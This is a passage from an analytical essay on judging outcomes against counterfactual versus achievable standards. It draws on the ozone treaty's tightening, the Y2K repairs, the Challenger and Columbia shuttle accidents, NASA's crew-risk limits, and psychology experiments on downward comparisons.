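score = (emissions without the treaty − actual emissions) ÷ (emissions without the treaty − best achievable emissions)

A treaty that changes nothing scores 0%, and one that achieves everything possible scores 100%. The score therefore combines a counterfactual standard with something like an achievable one. In an invented case, emissions start at 100 and the best achievable level is 5. A weak treaty cuts emissions to 50, and a strict one cuts them to 10.

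| What would have happened without a treaty | Weak treaty's score | Strict treaty's score |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions double to 200 | 77% | 97% |
| Industry cuts emissions to 60 anyway | 18% | 91% |

The weak treaty's score depends almost entirely on what we assume would have happened without it, but the strict treaty scores well either way. Murdoch and Sandler's evidence covers only the modest early cuts, so their argument seriously challenges the 1987 treaty on its own but is much weaker against the near-total phase-out that followed.

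### The first treaty was too weak

The original treaty required developed countries to freeze their use of five CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries could increase their use for ten years before their own cuts began.

Halving emissions could not have protected the ozone layer. CFC-12, the most common CFC, lasts about a century in the air, so about 1% of it disappears each year. In the mid-1980s its concentration was rising by about 4% a year, so people were adding about five times as much as was disappearing. If every country had halved its emissions at once, they would still have been adding about two and a half times as much as was disappearing. To stop the rise, they needed to cut emissions by about 80%.

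Slaper and colleagues (1996) compared projected skin cancer cases in the United States and north-western Europe under different versions of the rules. Cases could quadruple by 2100 with no restrictions and double under the 1987 treaty. Under the rules governments adopted in 1992, they would peak around 2060 at about 10% above normal.

The 1987 treaty would therefore have prevented about two-thirds of the extra cancers. A minister could have truthfully called this a great success compared with having no treaty, even though skin cancer would still have doubled. The 1992 rules show how much better governments could do within five years. Few people knew in 1987 that such deep cuts were feasible, so it would be unfair to blame the negotiators for not demanding them. But governments would have made a serious mistake if they had stopped there on the grounds that the treaty was much better than nothing.

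### Why governments kept tightening it

Instead, governments repeatedly tightened the treaty. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) lists the main changes. In London in 1990, governments added ten more CFCs and two other chemicals and tightened the schedules. In Copenhagen in 1992, they added methyl bromide, a pesticide, and hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which are milder substitutes for CFCs, and required developed countries to stop producing CFCs by 1996. They made further changes in 1997 and 1999. In Kigali in 2016, they agreed to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a later group of substitutes that do not deplete ozone but warm the climate.

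The treaty's design made this easier. Governments had to review the limits at least every four years in light of new science and technology. They could also tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list, and the change took effect automatically, without ratification by every parliament. Only adding new chemicals required ratification.

Researchers flew aircraft into the ozone hole in August and September 1987 and found strong evidence that chlorine was causing it. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Within weeks, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

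Governments also learned that the cuts were easier than they had expected. The political scientist Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives much of the credit to the treaty's technical panels. Their members included engineers from the companies that used the chemicals, who knew which uses they could give up and how soon. Electronics companies, for example, found they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning. Each review could therefore set limits close to what the best companies had just shown was possible. This resembles Judge Hand's reasoning about the tugs that carried radios, except that the panels found the leading companies before a disaster instead of after one.

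Other countries had reasons to follow. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund paid developing countries' extra costs. Companies that had invested in substitutes also had an interest in stricter rules, which would stop competitors from selling cheap CFCs.

The ozone treaty's modest first standard got stricter, but other modest standards might stay weak without the conditions that helped it. The chemicals had few producers, the substitutes worked, and satellites could photograph the damage. Governments also knew from the start that the first cuts might be inadequate, and they scheduled reviews before anyone could claim success.

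### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The treaty has phased out more than 99% of the production and use of the chemicals it controls. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from the 2022 United Nations assessment, as reported in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* by the World Meteorological Organization, which sponsors the assessments jointly with the UN's environment programme. Ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica have already fallen by about a third from their peak around 2000, relative to their level before the ozone hole.

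NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), from the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, lists an executive summary of the next assessment and gives the end of 2026 as the release date for the full report.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is poor evidence of how well the risk is being managed. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade because an unusually strong ring of winds kept the air over Antarctica cold. The amount of chlorine hardly changed between the two years.

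The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that the hole reached 10.5 million square miles. Newman estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still as common as in 2000. This counterfactual is much more modest than a world with two-thirds of its ozone gone, but it is more reliable because scientists measured the chemicals in 2000 and don't have to guess how industry would have behaved.

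### CFC-11 and vigilance after success

Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, since the treaty's global ban took effect in 2010. But Montzka and colleagues (2018) analysed air samples from remote stations and found that the concentration of CFC-11 was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. Emissions had apparently risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, most likely because somebody was making CFC-11 illegally.

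The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam manufacturers in China, and several admitted using CFC-11. Rigby and colleagues (2019) used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal producers. By 2019, global emissions had fallen to about their earlier level.

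Judged by what would have happened otherwise, the illegal production hardly mattered. If CFC-11 emissions had grown by 3% a year since 1987, they would have reached nearly 900,000 tonnes a year by 2018, and the extra 13,000 tonnes would have been less than 2% of that. Governments took the problem seriously because somebody was breaking the treaty's fixed limit, which allowed no production at all for foam. The limit gave other countries a clear reason to complain without having to argue about how bad the world might otherwise have been.

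The episode was a partial success for independent monitoring. Scientists detected an increase that governments' own reports had not shown, but they took about six years to detect and publish it. They never located all of it, because large parts of the world have no suitable stations nearby.

Some emissions are also legal, because the treaty exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, explain that governments allowed this because they assumed that only 0.5% would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the researchers put the real share at about 3.6%, and that feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, when experts had expected it to fall. Together, the higher leakage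 and growing use make emissions about 19 times what they would have been if use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5% had escaped.

The researchers estimate that, at current rates, feedstock emissions will delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years, to 2073. This is much later than the UN's date of 2040, probably because the researchers track chlorine and bromine in the air, which will take longer than ozone to return to 1980 levels. The 99% phase-out figure excludes feedstocks, so someone who relied on it would think the job was nearly finished.

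The signs are mixed on whether governments will stay vigilant. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs, the first time they had done this to any country. They are also investigating why measured emissions of HFC-23, a strong greenhouse gas, exceed what countries report. But Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a warning from WMO that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. If the stations that found the CFC-11 had closed in 2010, the treaty would have seemed more successful even though it was working less well.

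Governments have also reduced the fund for developing countries. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) gives the previous three-year budget as a record $965 million. The treaty's technical panel had estimated that 2027 to 2029 would require between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion, but governments agreed on $695 million, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). The cut doesn't necessarily reflect complacency, since the United States and Australia had argued earlier in the year that the previous budget far exceeded what countries needed. New Zealand had also complained that such overestimates left a lot of money unspent. Whether the new budget is enough will be easier to judge when the HCFC phase-out deadline arrives in 2030.

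### When successful prevention looks like a false alarm

When a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, the warning can look mistaken afterwards. The year-2000 computer problem is a good example. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so engineers feared that computers would read "00" as 1900 and fail. The US Commerce Department estimated that American governments and businesses spent about $100 billion on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided the danger had been a hoax.

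A quiet New Year was weak evidence for that view. Suppose someone thought in 1998 that there was a 50% chance the problem was serious, and expected the repairs to work if it was. They would have expected a quiet New Year either way, so when it came, they should still have thought the chance was 50%. To learn more, they would have needed to look at places where nobody had made the repairs, or at what the engineers had found while making them.

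The economist John Quiggin made the first kind of comparison in *The Y2K Scare* (2005). Some countries and many small businesses that had done little to prepare also had few serious problems. He concluded that much of the spending was wasteful and that fixing systems as they failed would often have been cheaper. This comparison is better evidence than the lack of serious failures at New Year alone, but it probably overstates the waste, because the unprepared often used software that suppliers had already repaired for customers elsewhere and tended to depend less on old, custom-built systems.

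Engineers who worked on the repairs point to the faults they found in testing, and some of the faults they missed did harm. A computer at a hospital in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and so gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The problem was real, but some of the money was wasted. Treating the whole effort as either a triumph or a hoax teaches little about how much to spend next time.

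The ozone treaty has mostly avoided this kind of dismissal, partly because the hole appeared before governments acted and still returns every spring. If they had banned CFCs in 1975, based on Molina and Rowland's theory, the hole might never have formed. That ban would have protected people better than the treaty did, but it would have been harder to defend, because critics could have said that chemical companies lost a profitable product over an unconfirmed theory.

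People who prevent disasters therefore have good reason to describe what would have happened otherwise, though the thought that things could have been worse may also weaken the motive to improve. They can make their claims easier to check by publishing their forecasts before they act, including the growth rates they assume and the damage they expect if nobody acts. Critics can then compare the early part of the forecast with events, and the forecasters can't choose a more frightening forecast afterward.

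## The Space Shuttle: how surviving each flight lowered the standard

Governments tightened the ozone treaty as they learned more, whereas NASA's managers accepted more damage to the seals in the Space Shuttle's booster rockets each time a damaged seal held. This lowered the standard, though nobody at NASA had ever decided to lower it. On 28 January 1986 one of the seals failed, and the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

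Each shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments, and putty shielded them from the heat. The designers expected that hot gas would never touch either ring. The backup ring mattered because NASA required most of the shuttle's systems to tolerate a failure and still bring the crew home.

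### How damage became acceptable

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to 1977, four years before the first flight. Thiokol had calculated that pressure inside the booster would squeeze the joints tighter, but a test showed that it pushed them open. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. A Marshall memo in 1979 repeated the objection, and the Commission found no reply.

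| Date | What engineers found | What managers then accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 to 1980 | Pressure opens the joint | The same basic design, with larger rings and thicker shims |
| November 1981 | Hot gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches on the second flight | More flights, with no mention at the next top-level review |
| December 1982 | The backup ring might not seal once the joint opens | A waiver of the rule requiring a backup |
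| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints on one flight | Erosion up to a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches |
| January 1985 | Soot had blown past primary rings on the coldest launch so far | A condition that Thiokol called "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| June 1985 | A primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed | A formal bar on launches, which a manager waived for every later flight |

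The calculated maximum loss from a ring was 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had found that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, so NASA had a margin of about 5% and kept flying. Then a ring in the joint at a booster's nozzle lost almost twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, told the Commission that the calculation covered only rings that had sealed, and this one had not. He thought the leak test before launch had used too little pressure to expose a bad ring, so NASA raised the pressure.

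This explanation was reasonable, but it came after the calculation had failed. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that the failure should have made NASA doubt its similar calculation for the joints between segments.

The leak test also caused damage. It blew air through the joint, which left holes in the putty, and hot gas then came through the holes in narrow jets. When NASA raised the pressure of the nozzle test from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damaged nozzle rings rose from 12% to 56%. At 200 pounds it was 88%. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol knew about the connection but used the higher pressure because a weaker test could miss a ring that didn't seal.

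Mulloy said that the reviews before each launch checked whether the latest damage was within NASA's "experience base". In effect, NASA had replaced a fixed requirement with a comparator standard based on its own earlier flights. Each time a flight survived worse damage, the experience base widened, so the next flight could have even worse damage and still pass.

Even the formal bar on launches came to have little effect. Mulloy waived it for six flights and then for *Challenger*. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem, although its engineers were still looking for a fix. When the Commission asked Brian Russell of Thiokol why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the *Challenger* launch, NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy said was an error.

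### The night before the launch

When *Challenger* launched, its joints were at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. In flight, a ring had to seal within a fraction of a second. Thiokol had tested how quickly a squeezed ring springs back to follow a widening gap. At 100°F the ring never lost contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

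Thiokol advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53°F. Marshall's managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it that night, although their engineers still objected. The senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the advice or the objections, and the Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts. Thiokol witnesses testified that they had felt pressure to prove the launch unsafe, when they normally had to prove that it was safe.

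The managers looked for a link between cold and damage, but they compared only the flights with damaged rings. Temperatures on those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. When the Commission added the flights without ring damage, the link became clear. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 tries. The leak test could explain some of this, because all four cold flights came after NASA raised the test pressure for these joints. But six of the 15 flights at the higher pressure had damage in these joints, including all four cold ones, and that would still happen by chance only about once in 90 tries. Anyone with the flight records could have made this comparison that night.

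### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the accident because she suspected managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the launch schedule. She concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that they had not. The waivers that looked like violations to outsiders were a standard NASA procedure, and the managers had mostly followed it.

She called this the "normalization of deviance". A group sees something that departs from what it expected, examines it, finds a technical reason to accept it, and carries on. When no disaster follows, the group comes to expect the departure, and a slightly larger one no longer looks alarming. Schedules and budgets influence which reasons people find convincing, but all this can happen without anyone believing that they are risking lives.

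Much of the testimony supports her. Michael Weeks, who signed the 1983 waiver at NASA headquarters, said the boosters had seemed among the "least worrisome things" in the programme. Glynn Lunney, who approved the waiver at a lower level, thought the backup ring would work unless a joint's dimensions were unusually bad. Several documents still listed the joint as having a backup long after NASA had officially decided it could not rely on one. In August 1985 Thiokol told headquarters that the lack of a good backup was a critical problem, but that it was safe to keep flying.

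Other evidence fits Vaughan's account less well. NASA's rules required Marshall to report the bar on launches to the next level of management, but managers there apparently never learned of it. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his company's vice president for engineering in July 1985 that a similar failure in a joint between segments could kill the crew. So people did not always follow the rules, and not everyone had come to see the damage as normal. Still, her explanation is more plausible than one in which dozens of people knowingly risked a crew. It also suggests that punishing rule-breakers would not have been enough, because most of the steps towards the accident were within the rules.

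### What 24 safe flights could prove

Before *Challenger*, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. He observed that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

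The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − risk) to the 24th power. The last column of the table multiplies this by the risk to give the chance of 24 safe flights followed by a loss, which is what happened.

| Risk per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights | Chance of 24 safe flights, then a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 0.80% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 0.79% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 0.10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | 0.001% |

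The first 24 flights, all safe, were only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the engineers'. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should have raised the probability of the managers' figure from 50% to 56%. It would have taken about 300 safe flights in a row to favour the managers' figure by a factor of 20, and the shuttle flew only 135 times in total. The loss of the 25th flight outweighed all the safe flights before it, because a loss was a thousand times as likely under the engineers' figure.

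NASA could have learned this before losing a shuttle. Feynman pointed out that unless failures are extremely rare, near failures will turn up first, and the eroded rings were near failures. Officials took comfort that the erosion on one flight went only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. That bridge would not have a safety factor of three, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all.

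Feynman also checked the managers' figure against other rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He guessed that mature designs failed about 1 time in 50 and that great care might get the failure rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials replied that these rockets carried no people, and that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

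NASA also lowered its standard for the shuttle's main engines. Under the original rule, an engine part could fly for a certain time only if two samples had each run for twice that long without failing. Cracks then appeared in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA set the limit for all such blades at 1,375 seconds. That left no margin, and the cracks may have started earlier. Officials also stopped counting a crack as a failure unless the blade broke.

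The shuttle's flight software was the exception. A separate group tested it as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error as serious even though no flight had been at risk. Feynman found no sign that this standard had slipped, although some managers had recently proposed cutting the tests because the results had been so good. NASA was therefore able to hold a strict standard for years under the same budget and schedule pressures. But new software is cheaper to test than a new booster, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the people who managed the boosters.

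### Foam and the loss of *Columbia*

NASA redesigned the booster joints and flew 87 more missions without losing a crew. If the risk was still 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 42% chance of that happening. On 1 February 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing seven more people.

The cause was a piece of insulating foam that came off the external fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing, making a hole in its heat shield. Hot gas entered through the hole during the return. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, found the same pattern as with the O-rings. The original design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the shuttle, but foam came off on the first flight and on at least 65 of the 79 flights for which the board had pictures. The shuttles kept returning with damaged tiles, technicians kept replacing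 the tiles, and managers came to think of foam as a maintenance problem.

In October 2002, two flights before *Columbia*'s last, a large piece of foam came off the same part of the tank and dented one of the boosters. Managers asked for a study of the cause but let flights continue before it was finished. After *Columbia* launched, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the damaged wing while the shuttle was in orbit. Managers didn't pursue the requests, partly because they already believed foam couldn't do serious harm. The board later fired a similar piece of foam at a section of wing and made a hole about 16 inches across.

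The board concluded that NASA's culture and organisation contributed as much to the accident as the foam did. Vaughan testified before the board and helped it compare the two accidents. Two cases in one agency don't show how common this kind of drift is elsewhere, but the second is useful evidence because it happened after NASA had studied the first and promised to change.

Near the end of the programme, NASA's analysts recalculated the risk of the early flights, using later knowledge of failures such as foam strikes. They estimated it at about 1 in 10 per flight, falling to about 1 in 90 by the last flights in 2011. If so, even the engineers of 1986 were much too optimistic. The flights up to *Challenger* can't show whether the early risk was that high, because 24 safe flights followed by a loss are about equally likely at 1 in 10 and at 1 in 100. The analysts also had to judge how dangerous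 the old equipment would have been, so the figure is uncertain. Still, the estimates suggest that the shuttle became much safer over 30 years, even though managers twice allowed a particular standard to fall until people died.

### Whether hindsight creates the pattern

Every complex machine operates with known flaws, and engineers accept most of them for good reasons. The Columbia board counted about 4,200 shuttle parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and NASA had granted waivers for about 3,200 of them. After an accident, investigators trace the history of the one waiver that mattered but rarely look at the thousands that caused no accident, so a series of ordinary decisions looks like steady movement towards disaster. A waiver alone can't be treated as a sign of drift, because NASA would then have had to ground the shuttle permanently.

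This objection is right about waivers, and it is right that survival is sometimes good evidence. Much of the boosters' design came from the Air Force's Titan rocket, on which hot gas also passed through the putty to the O-rings. More than a thousand such joints had flown on Titan with no failure, so its engineers could reasonably tolerate the flaw.

But some signs of drift are visible before an accident, and an outsider could look for them in any programme:

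- **The trend in the damage.** The main engines had 13 serious failures in their first 125,000 seconds of running and only three in the next 125,000, which is what one would hope to see when engineers are fixing a new design. In the joints between booster segments, damage went from one of the first nine flights to six of the next 15.
- **What happens when a prediction fails.** Engineers who understand a flaw can say in advance how bad it will get. When the 0.171-inch erosion broke the 0.090-inch limit, managers explained why the limit had not applied and kept flying.
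- **The reason for accepting the flaw.** A test under the worst expected conditions is a good reason. The fact that the last flight came back is a poor one when the damage varies from flight to flight for reasons nobody fully understands.
- **Whether standards ever get stricter.** If honest judgement produces the changes, some of them should go against the schedule.

None of these tests proves that a disaster is coming. A team that applied them to the shuttle in 1985 would probably have raised some false alarms about other parts, and each would have cost money and delayed flights. But by the summer of 1985, NASA and Thiokol had enough information to show that the O-rings failed at least the first three tests. Setting the limit in advance helps, as with the learning curve at Bristol. A damaged seal that holds is a near miss, and as Tinsley, a management researcher at Georgetown University,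 observes, organisations often fail to learn from near misses.

### The crew-loss limits for today's vehicles

NASA now sets numerical limits on the chance of losing a crew. They vary greatly with the mission.

| Mission | Risk of losing a crew | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing and SpaceX capsules to the space station | 1 in 270 | Limit in the contracts |
| First two Artemis Moon landings, launch to splashdown | 1 in 30 | Limit |
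| Space Shuttle, 1981 to 2011 | About 1 in 70 | Actual losses |
| Apollo Moon missions | 1 in 10 | Estimate |

The lunar figures come from Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk*. NASA would accept a 1 in 30 chance of killing the crew on each landing, which is more than twice the shuttle's actual rate of loss and adds up to about 1 in 15 over two landings. The higher risk is partly an allowance for difficulty, since landing on the Moon is much harder than reaching a space station. The limit is still three times stricter than the Apollo figure.

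An agency can end up applying several limits to the same risk. The contracts for the capsules limit the risk of death or permanent disability for any crew member to 1 in 270. But in 2018 NASA's certification review was using 1 in 150 and its chief safety officer 1 in 200, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Again Warns of More Commercial Crew Delays*. A capsule with a risk of 1 in 180 would have met the review's limit but not the other two. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, asked NASA to settle how it would judge the capsules. NASA later documented that both companies had met the contract's limit, Boeing in August 2019 and SpaceX in March 2020.

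Boeing's Starliner capsule first carried astronauts in June 2024. It lost the ability to manoeuvre as it approached the space station, and NASA brought it home empty. In February 2026 NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, after investigators found hardware failures, poor decisions by leaders and gaps in the equipment's qualification testing. The testing gaps weaken the 1 in 270 figure most, because a calculated risk is only as reliable as the tests behind it. SpaceX's capsule has done much better, and had flown 12 crewed missions for NASA when the NASA Office of Inspector General published *NASA's Management of Its Commercial Crew Program* (2026). But a capsule as risky as the shuttle would have an 84% chance of completing 12 missions safely, so this record alone can't show that SpaceX meets the limit either.

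Outside overseers were slow to see how serious the Starliner flight had been. Tribou's 2025 article *Watchdog panel’s annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue* reported that NASA's independent safety panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, at first commended the agency's handling of the flight. According to a summary NASA published a year later, the panel's next report called on the agency to declare mishaps and serious close calls promptly. Live Science's *Bungled Boeing Starliner mission was the highest order of mishap* reported that Jared Isaacman, who had become NASA's head in December 2025, called leadership's decision-making the most troubling failure in the case.

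The panel was more direct about the Moon. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III* (2026) reports that the panel objected to the "stacking of firsts" in a single mission, including the first landing at the lunar south pole, the first use of new spacesuits and the first crewed use of SpaceX's Starship lander, which has to refuel in space. Within days NASA changed the plan. Artemis III will now test whether one or both landers can meet the crew capsule in Earth orbit in 2027, and the first landing will follow in 2028. The change made the next step smaller, though the panel may deserve only part of the credit, because Isaacman said NASA had already been moving in this direction.

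NASA's inspector general still found gaps in March 2026. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) reports that the landers' uncrewed practice landings don't have to include life support, airlocks, or the elevator that Starship's astronauts would need to get back inside from the surface. NASA officials called the decision to leave out life support a careful choice based on risk, cost and schedule. NASA Office of Inspector General's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* warns that NASA will have no way to rescue the crew if a lander fails badly.

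NASA also requires that astronauts be able to fly the lander by hand, and it disagrees with SpaceX about whether Starship meets the requirement. The inspector general thinks SpaceX may ask for a waiver to stay on schedule. NASA granted one for the company's space station capsule, but SpaceX had already flown a cargo version of that capsule for years. The Starship lander won't have a comparable record before it carries a crew. NASA has agreed to review the earlier waiver for lessons that apply to the Moon.

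## Experiments on the thought that it could have been worse

Each time a shuttle came back with a damaged seal, NASA's managers could tell themselves that the damage might have been worse. The programme's history can't show how much this kind of thought, called a downward comparison, affected them, because schedules and budgets pushed them in the same direction. Psychologists can isolate its effect by asking some participants, chosen at random, to make the comparison and watching what they do.

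### The wake-up call and the Pangloss effect

The thought that something could have been worse can be frightening or comforting. McMullen and Markman (2000), in *Downward Counterfactuals and Motivation*, predicted that the two feelings would have opposite effects. A driver who nearly crashes while talking on the phone may vividly imagine the crash and put the phone away. They called this a "wake-up call". Another driver may compare the crash with having arrived safely, feel lucky, and keep using the phone while driving. They called this the "Pangloss effect", after the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes he lives in the best of all possible worlds.

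In Study 1, 58 psychology students imagined having $10,000 invested. They would lose half of it if the price fell below 30 and double it if the price rose above 60. They all saw the same 30 days of prices, which fell as low as 32, never rose above 48, and ended at 45. Each student then received one of three pieces of advice, supposedly from a financial adviser. One group was told to focus on what could have happened, another to compare what they had with what could have happened, and the control group to think only about the end result.

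Study 2 repeated this with 45 students and added questions about their feelings. Study 3 used a real event, and the researchers asked 53 students about their grades on a recent exam, their first in a course. One group vividly imagined getting a worse grade, another compared their actual grade with a worse one, and the controls described their thoughts about the exam. All the students then said how hard they planned to study, and the researchers averaged the answers into a motivation score.

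| Result | Dwelt on the worse outcome | Controls | Compared reality with the worse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: left the investment | 12 of 19 | 7 of 22 | 1 of 18 |
| Study 1: average amount withdrawn | $7,395 | $4,955 | $2,112 |
| Study 2: left the investment | 87% | 60% | 27% |
| Study 2: average amount withdrawn | $8,400 | $5,667 | $2,964 |
| Study 3: motivation score | 3.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

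The order is the same every time, and the difference between the first and last columns is convincing. In Study 1 the counts were 12 of 19 and 1 of 18, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 2,000 tries. But complacency means making less effort than usual, so the comparison with the controls matters more, and the evidence from that comparison is weaker.

Psychologists conventionally call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Both of Study 1's comparisons with the controls meet this standard on the chi-square test that McMullen and Markman used. On an exact test, which is more reliable for small groups, the probability is 6.3% for the wake-up call and 5.4% for the Pangloss effect, so both narrowly miss it.

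They reported the Pangloss effect in Study 2 as significant, with a chi-square of 3.40. An ordinary two-sided test requires 3.84 for significance at the 5% level, and the p-value here is about 6.5%. The result would be significant on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, but so would the study's wake-up result, a chi-square of 2.73, which they described as only approaching significance. In Study 3 the wake-up effect was significant, but the Pangloss effect was not, with a p-value of 12%.

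The small groups largely explain this. In the first two studies combined, 5 of the 33 students who made the comforting comparison left the investment, compared with 16 of 37 controls. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 100 tries. The Pangloss effect is therefore probably real in this setting, but there were too few students to tell how large it is.

A bigger problem is that leaving an investment isn't a form of effort, and it isn't obviously wise either. The final price of 45 was halfway between the two limits. If it was equally likely to reach either one first, a student who stayed would gain $2,500 on average, so the students who "woke up" may have made the worse choice. An adviser who tells clients to dwell on a near-collapse also seems to be hinting that they should sell. Study 3 comes closer to testing effort, but it measured only intentions. The researchers ended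 it with an exercise to encourage everyone, so that the experiment wouldn't harm anyone's real studying.

The evidence that feelings explain the effect is mixed. In Study 2, students who felt more worry, fear and regret withdrew more money, as predicted. Relief had no such link with their decisions, and it was lowest among the students who made the comforting comparison. In Study 3, mood explained most of the effect.

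### Comparing a result with a better one

In a follow-up experiment that measured actual work, the same team asked students to find as many words as they could in ten sets of scrambled letters (Markman, McMullen and Elizaga, 2008, *Counterfactual thinking, persistence, and performance*). The researchers told every student that they had found half of the possible words, whatever their score. The students then thought about either a better or a worse result. Some imagined it vividly, and others compared it with their actual result. Finally, all the students worked on ten new puzzles for as long as they liked.

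| What students did before the second round | Average time on second round | Average words found |
|---|---|---|
| Compared their result with a better one | 15.1 minutes | 16.4 |
| Vividly imagined a worse result | 12.0 minutes | 14.6 |
| Vividly imagined a better result | 10.7 minutes | 12.1 |
| Compared their result with a worse one | 8.2 minutes | 11.6 |

The first group in the table judged themselves by something like an achievable standard, and the last group by something like a counterfactual one. The first group worked nearly twice as long as the last and found about 40% more words. They also had more useful ideas about what to do differently, such as looking for common letter combinations. People who think about how they could have done worse rarely learn how to do better. Students who only imagined a better result, without comparing it with their own, gained much less, so imagining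 success seems to be a poor substitute for judging oneself by a standard.

An earlier experiment by Neal Roese (1994), also with word puzzles, had a similar result. As McMullen and Markman describe it, people improved more after imagining better outcomes but felt better after imagining worse ones. *For Better and For Worse*, a study of gamblers, cites several experiments in which people tended to imagine better outcomes after failing and worse outcomes after succeeding. A manager whose plant has just had a good decade is likely to think about how much worse it could have been, at a time when little else is pushing the plant to improve.

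The follow-up had no control group, so it can't show whether the comforting comparison reduced effort or the others increased it. But the students had worked for an average of 10.4 minutes in the first round, which suggests that the last group did slow down. The researchers excluded seven students who had imagined better results when asked to imagine worse ones, leaving 80. The follow-up came from the same team, so it isn't an independent replication.

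Comparing yourself with something better brings no benefit when the situation can't recur or when you have no feasible way to change the result, according to the review *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning*. This is a reason to prefer achievable standards to perfect ones. Markman and colleagues found that dwelling on disaster made students work longer than the comforting comparison did, but they acknowledge that other psychologists expect it to lead to unproductive brooding. They also acknowledge that too much distress may make people give up over longer periods.

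### Near misses that look like successes

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a fictional manager of an uncrewed space mission. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped a review and had not investigated a possible design flaw. In one version of the story, the mission went smoothly. In another, a near miss, the flaw caused trouble, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. In a third, the sun was in the wrong position and the spacecraft was lost.

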